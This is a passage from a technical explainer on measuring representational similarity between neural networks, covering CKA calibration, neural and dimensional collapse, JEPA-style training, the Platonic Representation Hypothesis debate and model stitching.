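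Shuffling the rows of one model lowers the average CKA to 1/(n−1) = 1/99, or about 0.01. The critical value at the 5% level is about 0.04, so the calibrated score is (1 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04) = 1. Calibration leaves any raw score of 1 unchanged, provided the critical value is below 1.

Both models separate cats from dogs, but telling 100 photographs apart takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and each representation carries only 1 bit. Someone who received a representation and had to guess which photograph produced it would be right one time in 50. The two models hold the same information, since each representation can be recovered from the other, but the agreement score doesn't measure how much information that is.

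The mutual k-NN score depends on how the software breaks ties, because each cat has 49 other cats at distance zero and only 10 can count as its nearest neighbours. Random tie-breaking gives a score of 10/49, or 0.20, against a chance level of 0.10. If the software takes tied inputs in file order, both models get the same neighbours and the score is 1. Real networks rarely produce exact ties, so tiny remaining differences in distance determine the neighbours.

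### Neural collapse makes classifiers match

The same argument works for any number of classes. Papyan and colleagues found that in neural collapse, the class points end up equally far from their common centre, with a cosine of −1/(K−1) between any two of the K classes. For two classes the cosine is −1, as in the cat and dog example. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) gives the same geometry as a K-by-K table of inner products.

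Let $r_A$ be the distance from the centre to each class point in network A, and suppose every class has the same number of training images. The class points then average to zero, so centring changes nothing further. The similarity between images i and j is

$$(XX^{\top})_{ij} = r_A^2\,G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{same class}\\ -\dfrac{1}{K-1} & \text{different classes}\end{cases}$$

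A second network that has collapsed on the same classes has $YY^{\top} = r_B^2\,G$, with the same G. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{r_A^2\,r_B^2\,\lVert G\rVert_F^2}{r_A^2\,\lVert G\rVert_F \; r_B^2\,\lVert G\rVert_F} = 1$$

G depends only on the labels, so the architecture, the width, the random starting weights and the images don't affect it. Two networks that had memorised the same randomly assigned labels and fully collapsed on them would therefore also have a CKA of 1 on the training images. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) discusses earlier experiments with random labels that support the idea that collapse can happen whatever the inputs look like.

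Calibrating against shuffled data does not rule out this agreement, because collapse lowers the baseline that a score has to beat. For collapsed representations of n images from K classes, the average shuffled CKA is (K−1)/(n−1), which is 0.0009 for 10 classes and 10,000 images. Unrelated models whose points varied equally along 1,000 directions would score about 0.1 on the same images.

In *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck*, Wang and Palmer (2023) independently trained two ResNet-50 image networks with a loss that draws images of the same class together. On datasets with 10 and 100 classes, the networks' representations became closer to linear transformations of each other during training as the variation within classes shrank. Wang and Palmer regard this compression as beneficial because the networks keep the information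 that predicts the label and discard the rest.

The exact result needs fairly special conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of neural collapse in language models, lists noise-free labels and training past zero error among them. Ordinary text doesn't provide noise-free labels, because the same opening words can have several continuations. It's unclear how far the result extends to new images. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found neural collapse only on training data and another that found it on new images and even new classes.

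Even on training data, collapse is rarely complete. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its representations formed five tight clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones. Without using the original labels, they split each cluster in two with an automatic clustering method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. The classifier sorted new images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

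Some differences between networks also survive collapse. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five small networks on handwritten digits until they reached neural collapse, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. They rotated each network's final classifier to fit another network's representations and recorded the average output for each digit. In all 20 pairings, they could correctly identify from these averages which network the classifier came from. The study covers one small architecture and one easy dataset, but it shows that collapsed networks can share almost all their geometry and still be distinguishable.

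A CKA near 1 between two such classifiers mostly shows that they separate the same classes. To test whether they also represent differences within a class similarly, such as those between one airplane and another, a researcher can subtract each class's average representation and compute CKA on what remains.

### Constant codes and missing directions

A completely collapsed model gives every input the same vector. Centring then turns the whole table of representations into zeros, so ordinary CKA is 0 divided by 0. RSA is also undefined, because all the distances are zero. But the raw cosine similarity between any two of the model's representations is exactly 1, as long as the vector isn't zero. Without centring, the CKA formula also gives 1 for any two models that have collapsed to non-zero vectors, even if those vectors are unrelated.

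Rounding errors usually keep a real collapsed network's outputs from being exactly identical, so the software still returns a CKA score. Because CKA ignores overall scale, this score describes the pattern of the rounding errors.

Dimensional collapse can be nearly invisible even when only one of the two models has it. Suppose a model's variances along 512 directions fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we delete all but the first ten. The CKA between the original and the reduced model is

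$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10} 1/k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{512} 1/k^2}} \approx 0.97$$

although the deletion removed 57% of the total variance. This is the weakness that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* found in real networks.

### Why rewarding agreement causes collapse

A network that learns by matching two views of each input, such as two crops of one photograph, can match them perfectly by giving every input the same output. Training doesn't necessarily find this solution, and two recent theories address when it does.

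Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, leave out the network and train the representations directly. Each sample and each class label has a vector, and training pulls each sample's vector and its label's vector together. If every sample belongs to exactly one class, the classes don't interact. Each class settles at a point that depends on where it started, and the representations don't collapse.

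Now let a fraction r of the samples be ambiguous, so that all the labels pull on them. An ambiguous sample comes to rest at the average of the label vectors, $\bar v$. Each label comes to rest at the average of its own samples, of which a fraction 1−r sit with the label and a fraction r sit at $\bar v$:

$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v$$

This simplifies to $r(v_i - \bar v) = 0$, so any r above zero forces every label to the same point. The ambiguous samples pull the classes together, but slowly. Samples approach their labels at a rate γ, while the labels approach each other at about γr, so if 5% of samples are ambiguous, collapse is about 20 times slower than learning.

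Real networks showed the same two stages. Yao and colleagues trained image networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with label vectors that could change during training. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling. The loss measures the mismatch between images and labels, so the agreement that training optimized kept improving even as the networks became less able to tell the classes apart.

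De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, start from the collapsed state and ask whether a small departure from it will grow. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which a component called the predictor uses the representation of a visible part of an input to predict that of a hidden part or of the whole. The target comes from a "teacher", usually a copy of the network whose weights follow a moving average of the original's. In a linear version, each direction of the representation grows or shrinks at a rate λ that satisfies

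$$\lambda^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0$$

Here β is the speed at which the teacher follows the network, σ is the strength of the force that shrinks the direction, and μ is the ratio of the force that builds it up to σ. If μ is above 1, the last term is negative, so one solution for λ is positive and the direction grows. If μ is below 1, the direction decays. The number of directions with μ above 1 limits the rank of what emerges, so this theory covers dimensional collapse as well as complete collapse.

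Enlarging the predictor's starting weights increases the building force in proportion to the weights but the shrinking force in proportion to their square, which makes collapse more likely. β cannot change the sign of the last term, so in this model a moving-average teacher affects how fast a direction grows or shrinks, but not whether it grows or shrinks. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of models for tabular data. The theory describes only the early part of training, before the representations have moved far from collapse.

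### How training methods prevent it

Contrastive methods add a term that pushes the representations of different inputs apart. This rules out a constant code, but Jing and colleagues found that dimensional collapse can still occur.

Other methods, including SimSiam and BYOL, have no such term. They rely on a stop-gradient, which treats one view's representation as a fixed target at each step, so training moves only the other view's representation towards it. Yao and colleagues added a stop-gradient to their model, along with a learned linear map shared by both sides. Without the stop-gradient, the model could still settle only in the collapsed state whenever some samples were ambiguous. Adding the stop-gradient created other resting points in which the classes stay apart. On handwritten digits, accuracy then stabilised at a high level, although the network matched its targets less closely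 and the loss no longer fell as low as it had without the stop-gradient. These were single runs of 200 passes through the data, and Yao and colleagues note that collapse could still occasionally occur, particularly over longer training.

A stop-gradient doesn't guarantee that the network uses all its directions. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) attributes SimSiam's drop in performance with the smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 to partial dimensional collapse. It also points out that every unit can still have high variance when this happens. For example, 100 units with identical outputs can each have high variance, but together they use only one direction.

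VICReg, another method, addresses this by penalizing units that vary too little across inputs and different units that vary together. The 100 copies would incur only the second penalty. The moving-average teachers in standard JEPAs prevent trivial solutions but give no direct control over how the representations are distributed, as *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) observes.

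In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) proposed replacing the teacher and the stop-gradient with a single penalty called SIGReg. It projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a normal distribution with variance 1. If every possible projection matched that distribution, the representations would be spread equally in all directions, which would rule out both complete and dimensional collapse. They also proved that, for linear classifiers, an equal spread is the safest choice when the task is not known in advance.

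In practice the penalty is weaker than this. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 points to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted the points to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed SIGReg's test for being fully spread out, and scored better than genuine samples from the target distribution. When the points were confined to 32 dimensions, 90% of batches still passed. This happens because the variance of a collapsed cloud differs only slightly from one random direction to another. Across directions, these differences have a variance of 2(d−r)/(r(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions available and r the number used. Sampling a batch of size ℓ adds noise with a variance of about 2/ℓ. For 48 of 64 dimensions and 256 points, these variances are 0.010 and 0.008, so the noise is nearly as large as the differences that would reveal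 the collapse. Using more projections didn't help detect it, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did.

Networks trained with LeJEPA also used far fewer effective dimensions than they had available. Das and Chaudhari don't regard the unequal spread as a fault in itself. The part of the loss that matches views favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images, and accuracy improved when they stopped penalising this. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them separately. On the large ImageNet-1k dataset, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and reached a final accuracy 1.8 percentage points higher.

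### Scientific models on unfamiliar molecules

The examples so far come from arithmetic or from training runs set up to study collapse. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in models already in use. The team compared the last hidden layers of 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take 3D atomic positions as input, while others take text strings or protein sequences.

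On OMat24, a collection of materials that most of the atom-position models had trained on, the results fit the usual account of convergence. The more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Weak models differed from one another, and models resembled each other most when they had the same training data.

OMol25 contains large molecules unlike most of these models' training data. Almost all the models predicted energies poorly on it, yet their representations were more alike by two measures of overall arrangement. The representations also grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapse onto a low-information representation that lacks important chemical features.

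One of these measures, information imbalance, ranks each input's nearest neighbour in one model among that input's neighbours in another. The average rank, multiplied by 2/n, is near 0 if the first model's neighbours predict the second's and near 1 if they don't. For most pairs of models on OMol25, it was near 0 in both directions. But a score that counts only shared near neighbours fell on the same molecules.

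These two results are compatible. With 50,000 molecules, a nearest neighbour that ranks 500th in the other model contributes only 0.02 to the imbalance, though it falls far outside the 25 neighbours used for the local score. The models could therefore agree about broad groups of molecules and disagree about which individual molecules are most alike.

The evidence that the shared representation carries little information is less direct. Low imbalance in both directions means that two models hold similar information, as the two cat-and-dog models did, but doesn't show how much. The estimated number of dimensions was about 10 on both collections, which shows no sign of dimensional collapse. The main evidence for low information is the poor energy predictions. On inputs their training did not prepare them for, the models may instead largely pass on structure from the inputs in ways set by their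 architecture. That would resemble Usama and Chang's untrained language models, which agreed more than trained ones. Testing whether known properties of the molecules can be recovered from the representations would help separate the two explanations.

Either way, agreement rose as performance fell, so Edamadaka and colleagues treat a model as broadly reliable only if it is both accurate and similar to other accurate models.

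### Detecting collapse

Researchers most often check for collapse by measuring effective rank. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) tracks it throughout training. The paper also avoids the common low starting learning rate, which could let the representations collapse before SIGReg takes effect. Low effective rank is common even in large models. *Learning to Compress* (2025) trained a language model to produce text representations with 4,096 dimensions and found that the representations used on the order of 10 or 100 of them, depending on the training objective.

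Average cosine similarity is a useful additional check for collapse. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* computes it over 2,048 held-out representations, and it approaches 1 as they point more nearly in the same direction. It can mislead if all the vectors share a large offset. For example, the points (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 but are easy to tell apart.

Effective rank isn't a reliable measure of how much information a representation carries. A network in full neural collapse on 1,000 balanced classes has an effective rank of 999, which is high enough to suggest that it hasn't collapsed, yet it gives all the images of a class the same representation. A single unit that gives each of 100 inputs a different value from 1 to 100 has an effective rank of only 1, yet every input can be identified from its value.

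A low dimension also doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how many directions the points around each image spread in. Vision models with fewer such directions agreed more with other models and with human brain scans, and also performed better on ImageNet. We can't tell from these correlations whether the models agree because they learned the same features or because they retain fewer details on which to differ. In experiments with robot-control models, *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that raising the rank improved one training method and suppressing it harmed another, but rank was not the only factor.

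A more direct check is to count the distinct codes. This is simple for symbols, but for continuous representations one has to choose how close two points must be to count as the same. The count should also reflect how often each code occurs. The agents who pick A 95% of the time use two symbols, but their entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the effective number of symbols is 2^0.29, or about 1.2.

The third check is to try to recover individual inputs. One can alter each image slightly, compute its new representation and measure how often the nearest stored representation is the original image's. For a fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes and 50 images in each, the success rate can't exceed 2%, even though the effective rank is 999. The cat-and-dog models have the same limit.

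Recovery also depends on precision. The finer clusters that Yang and colleagues found inside their five classes were small compared with the distances between classes, so rounding or a little noise could hide them. Researchers can repeat the recovery test with increasing noise to find which distinctions are large enough for later layers to use reliably.

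## What do independently trained models still share after correction?

Most of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from one experiment, and the later dispute is largely about its design. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. They scored each pair of models by how many of the 10 nearest neighbours of each item the two models shared, using the best-matching pair of layers. The score rose roughly linearly with the language models' ability to predict text, and was also higher for better vision models.

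Agreement depended on training as well as ability. CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions, had the highest agreement scores, but these fell after further training to classify images. The language models that agreed most with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text or labels, also did best on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This doesn't show that agreement improves performance, since larger language models do better on most tests anyway.

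### What calibration removed

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated every score against shuffled pairings. They then measured how closely each score followed the language models' ranking by ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
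| Mutual k-NN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA over shared neighbours only | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They concluded that models are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships" and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one because models can match on neighbours without matching on distances. The distances didn't seem to match even among close neighbours, since a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs showed no agreement after calibration. The neighbour trend also appeared between language models and the larger video models they tried, but not the smaller ones.

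A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero, so some of CKA's trend survived calibration. Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may also have removed part of a real trend. The critical value comes from the best match in each shuffle, which can involve different layers from the best match in the real data. The invented numbers below show how this could happen. A small and a large language model each have two layers, which we compare with one layer of a vision model.

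| | Layer 1, real score (chance) | Layer 2, real score (chance) | Best score, calibrated | Layer 1 alone, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.42 (0.40) | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Large model | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Layer 1 has the best real score in both models, but layer 2 sets the chance level. Layer 2's chance level is higher in the large model, so the calibrated score falls with size even though layer 1's agreement with the vision model rises. The calibration still prevents false alarms, but it isn't designed to compare the size of real effects across models whose layers have different chance levels.

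Shi and colleagues found that chance levels rise with the effective dimension of the layers. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibrating the best score turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they chose the middle or last layer in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original sign. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question.

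### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

CKA differs from mutual k-NN in two ways. It covers all pairs of inputs instead of only near ones, and it depends on the sizes of similarities instead of only on which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain why one trend weakened and the other didn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates them with a two-by-two design:

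| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are related | Mutual k-NN | Spanning-tree overlap |
| Whether the distances also match | Mutual k-NN, weighted by distance agreement | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by distance agreement |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the shortest total length of links. To build one, go through the pairs of inputs from the closest to the furthest apart, and link a pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. With n inputs, this produces n−1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees, $T_A$ and $T_B$, have in common:

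$$\text{tree overlap} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

A tree over n inputs has n−1 of the n(n−1)/2 possible links, so each link in one tree has a 2/n chance of also being in an unrelated tree. For 1,024 inputs, this chance level is about 0.002.

The tree is global in the sense that it must connect all the inputs. If the inputs form two distant clusters, every input's nearest neighbours may lie in its own cluster, and in that case mutual k-NN contains no information about how the clusters relate. The tree, however, must include a link between them.

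The tree score ranked the same 204 model pairs almost exactly as mutual k-NN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Every pair scored significantly above chance on both measures, and scores generally rose with model size. The study concludes that models converge on relations at both scales.

To test distances, the study keeps the same shared links but gives each a weight. It first divides each model's distances by their 90th percentile, so that the units match. If one model's distance for a link is then r times the other's, with r at least 1, the link counts as

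$$w = r^{-1/\tau}$$

where a smaller τ is stricter. The last two columns show how much of the original, unweighted score remained on average.

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The decline is unsurprising, since a stricter test must give lower scores. All six percentages are close to what we would expect if the distances differed by a factor of about 1.2 on average. (If the logarithm of r has an exponential distribution with mean m, the expected weight is τ/(τ+m), and m = 0.17 gives 85%, 37% and 6%.) So the distances of shared links agree fairly well, though not exactly. This agreement is less impressive if such distances vary little to begin with, which may be the case in spaces of many dimensions.

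The stronger evidence is that the trend with model size also flattened as τ fell, at both scales and for both vision and language models. Part of this flattening could be noise, because at τ = 0.01 only links with nearly identical distances contribute much to the score, which leaves far fewer links to show a trend. The same pattern appeared with another distance measure and on 143 pairs of video and language models.

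As the test became stricter still, the share of model pairs with significant agreement fell faster at the global scale than at the local scale. At τ = 0.001, all 204 pairs had significant local agreement and 85.3% had significant global agreement. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% for local agreement and 40.2% for global agreement. This may be partly because the local measure uses more data. For 1,024 inputs, the neighbour lists contain 10,240 entries, while the tree has only 1,023 links.

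### How global is the tree?

The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link that can connect the input to the rest. One link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the links in any tree are nearest-neighbour links. For the words cat, dog, car and lorry in the first section, the tree has three links. Two of them, cat–dog and car–lorry, join nearest neighbours, and only the third connects animals with vehicles.

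In real pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly mutual k-NN with k = 1, which largely explains the correlation of 0.968. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grew with model size.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* acknowledges that individual links can be short, and calls the tree global because together they must span the whole set. That describes the tree fairly, but it doesn't support the conclusion about global convergence. Whether a nearest-neighbour link belongs to the tree depends only on the distances from one input. The evidence for global convergence therefore has to come from the roughly 12% of shared links that aren't nearest-neighbour links,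 and the trend is missing there.

### What happens with 15 million images

With 1,024 items, an item's 10 nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the data. They may not be very close, because a small collection often contains nothing that closely resembles a given photograph. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA, keeping the original 1,024 items as queries but searching for their neighbours in much larger collections, or galleries.

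| Gallery | 10 neighbours as a share of the gallery | Agreement with k = 10 | Agreement with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 1% | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The neighbours did become more alike. In the vision model, the cosine similarity for k = 10 rose from 0.72 with 1,024 items to 0.89 with a million, and in the language model from 0.40 to 0.70. But the two models had fewer neighbours in common as the galleries grew. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car photographed from another angle. Most of the remaining matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

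Agreement stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the gallery. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories and that there is no evidence that they converge on finer distinctions. Agreement between language models and video or audio models also fell when k was fixed and the galleries grew to as many as 100,000 items.

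One objection is that, if k is fixed, matching the k nearest neighbours becomes a stricter test as the gallery grows. Shi and colleagues make this precise. The two models disagree about a neighbour when a difference between them moves an item across the boundary around the k nearest. As the gallery becomes denser, that boundary moves inwards, and smaller differences are enough to move an item across it. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected number of replaced neighbours depends only on these crossings. A drop from 0.135 to 0.008 therefore means that the models agree less about finer distinctions, not that they agree less than the first experiment suggested.

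The size of the drop is still informative, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large galleries. Shi and colleagues also conjecture that if a smooth distortion relates two models, their overlap at fixed k levels off above zero however large the gallery becomes. If they are right, the overlap reaches zero only if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together.

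The same-modality comparison shows that the score can stay high in a large gallery. But two vision models receive the same pixels, so they can agree about near-identical photographs without having learned to, which a vision model and a language model cannot do. Some of the gap between same-modality and cross-modality scores may therefore come from the inputs instead of from what the models learned.

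Relative to chance, agreement is higher in the larger set. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 items is about 14 times the chance level, while 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that chance isn't the relevant comparison for a claim of convergence, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

### Missing information or different organisation?

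Huh and colleagues had anticipated that captions might limit agreement, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows and a photograph can't show everything a sentence can express. They suggested that the amount of information the inputs share limits how closely two models can agree, and found that more detailed captions raised the agreement score. They left open whether this limit matters in practice.

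Koepke and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using machine-written captions of up to 500 words for each image. Agreement increased with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then stopped rising. It was 83–92% as high as agreement between good vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions of largest variation, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA, which uses the order of all the distances. RSA was 0.75 with only the three largest directions and fell to 0.55 when the rest were added. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently.

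Two things make this less certain. First, the language models' vectors were averages over all the words of a caption, and averaging several hundred words may blur the details that the longer captions added. Second, the language models agreed closely with one another on the order of images within a class, at 0.94 to 0.98, but they all processed the same captions.

Second, the results don't divide neatly into shared coarse structure and unshared fine structure. Within a single class, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this standard, the models agreed about as well on which dogs of one breed look alike as on which classes do. But comparing 50 photographs within a class is still a coarser test than finding the ten closest matches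 among 15 million.

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that agreement will keep rising as language models improve. The 204 pairs can't test this well, because their language models date from 2023 or earlier. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line relating the older models' ability to their agreement with DINOv2, then used it to predict the newer models' agreement. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, because agreement had levelled off. When they measured it by text prediction or common sense, as in the original work, the line still had some predictive value. The vision models stayed the same throughout, so better ones might raise the limit, although agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

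Koepke and colleagues also tried matching several captions to one image, and several images to one caption. The usual score fell even though all the extra pairings were valid. They see this as a flaw in the measure rather than the models, since real images and descriptions rarely match one to one.

### How far the three readings conflict

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gröger and colleagues describe a measurement as local, while Koepke and colleagues describe the same measurement as coarse. The nearest 1% of a collection is local compared with the whole collection, but coarse compared with the distinctions a model can draw. The Aristotelian hypothesis doesn't specify a scale. Results from the large galleries support it if "neighbours" means the nearest 1%. If "neighbours" means the few most similar items among everything a model might encounter, the same results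 count against the hypothesis when a vision model is compared with a language model, though much less when both models handle the same kind of data.

The gallery result also does not directly conflict with the claim that models share relations but not distances. The first comes from varying how fine the relations are, and the second from varying how closely the distances have to match. Both could be right if vision and language models agree on broad groups, disagree on the details, and place even the shared groups at somewhat different distances from each other.

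The studies disagree about global structure. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it converges, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* finds convergence in the tree. Shi and colleagues' analysis weakens both conclusions, because the negative result may depend on calibrating the best layer pair and the tree result rests mostly on nearest neighbours. Fixing the layers in advance and scoring only the tree links that don't join nearest neighbours would test both conclusions better.

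The evidence supports a modest version of the Platonic hypothesis. Vision and language models trained on different kinds of data agree on broad similarities far more than expected by chance, and up to a point they agree more as they become more capable. Nothing so far shows that they are approaching the same representation. That stronger claim is hard to refute with present models, because its defenders can always expect later models to complete the convergence, but the levelling-off of agreement in recent language models is evidence against it.

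### Dimensions that recur across 162 vision models

A single score can't show what models agree about. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, addressed this by splitting each model's representation into parts and looking for the same parts elsewhere. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, and computed the table S of similarities between photographs for each model. They then approximated each table with 50 dimensions:

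$$S \approx WW^{\top}, \qquad W \geq 0$$

Each column of W is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red objects. For every pair of models, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions one to one and measured the similarity of each match. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its counterparts in the other models, calibrated by shuffling the photographs.

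Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The procedure isn't perfectly repeatable. Independent runs on the same model gave a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of what was achievable. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom. Universality is therefore a more convincing sign of learning than the overall agreement between the language models in Usama and Chang's study, which was higher before training than after.

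To find out what 1,059 dimensions contained, the researchers showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights in each. People found no clear pattern in 78% of cases for the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% for the most universal. In 80% of cases for the most universal dimensions, they saw a shared kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a shared appearance. About 78% of the variation in the most universal dimensions was between object categories, while about 71% of the variation in the least universal was within them. These results, which come only from models that process images, fit Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement is strongest on broad categories.

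The shared dimensions seem to contain more than category labels. Collapse could explain some of this agreement, because many of these models learned to classify objects, and classifiers that keep only the category will agree about categories. But models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (0.76). Both relationships remained after controlling for how strongly each model grouped images by category.

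These shared dimensions are only part of what each model represents, and its geometry depends about as much on the dimensions it doesn't share. Removing a universal dimension from a model's similarity table did about as much damage as removing a model-specific one, and the correlation between a dimension's universality and the damage was 0.01.

The results give less support to the idea that better models converge. A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and parameter count (0.08). Huh and colleagues found that stronger vision models agreed more on neighbours, so whether better models converge may depend on the measure or the choice of models.

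Architecture and the amount of training data made no significant difference either. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to be conclusive. Among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by comparing images had clearly more universal dimensions than the others, but the difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The training task did matter among 23 networks with the same architecture and images, where those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. People also built all the models for purposes they find useful, which could itself favour human-like categories.

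### When agreement goes with better performance

If agreement is a sign of a more accurate model of the world, it should accompany better performance. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, found that the link between agreement and performance depends on whether the two kinds of data contain the same useful information.

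One experiment used pairs of inputs with some features in common and some found in only one of the two. The correct answer depended on a fixed number of features, and the researchers varied how many of these were shared. They trained a separate network on each kind of input. When the answer depended only on shared features, networks that agreed more also performed better. As the answer depended more on unshared features, the highest agreement any pair of networks reached fell, and the correlation between agreement and performance dropped towards zero and was sometimes negative. Deeper networks performed better throughout, so improvement didn't require agreement.

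Damaging the Wikipedia data by deleting characters from the captions and replacing pixels in the images produced a similar pattern. Better language models agreed more with DINOv2 at 5% damage, but this relationship had vanished at 25%. This test is less direct because damage removes shared information without adding anything useful to the captions or images.

The correlation between agreement and performance also varied widely across existing datasets. In one, each example paired an image of a digit with a recording of someone saying it, and either was enough to identify the digit. The correlation was 0.94 for the image networks and 0.97 for the audio networks. In four datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm in videos, where words, voices and faces can each contribute different information, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53.

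Low agreement between a vision model and a language model can mean that each has kept something useful that the other's data lacks, so forcing them to agree can do harm. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) found that training representations to match lowered performance when most of the information needed for a task was in only one kind of data. Matching still appeared to help detect sarcasm from video and sound, where the answer depends largely on combining the two.

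## If one model can use another's representations, do they hold the same information?

The agreement scores discussed so far compare two tables of numbers, but don't test whether either model could use the other's representations. Researchers can test this by stitching, which means joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another and measuring how well the combination performs. If it performs well, the second network can use what the first one computed. This is a much weaker result than showing that the two networks hold the same information, though many researchers have taken it as evidence that they do.

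### How stitching works

Suppose networks A and B both classify photographs. A is the sender and B is the receiver.

1. Run a photograph through A up to a chosen layer.
2. Apply a map T, the stitch, to the resulting representation. T is usually affine, which means that it multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
3. Feed the result into B's remaining layers, which produce a label.
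4. Train T on labelled photographs so that these labels are correct, without changing A or B.
5. Compare the accuracy on new photographs with B's own accuracy. If the stitched network does at least as well, A and B count as compatible at that layer.

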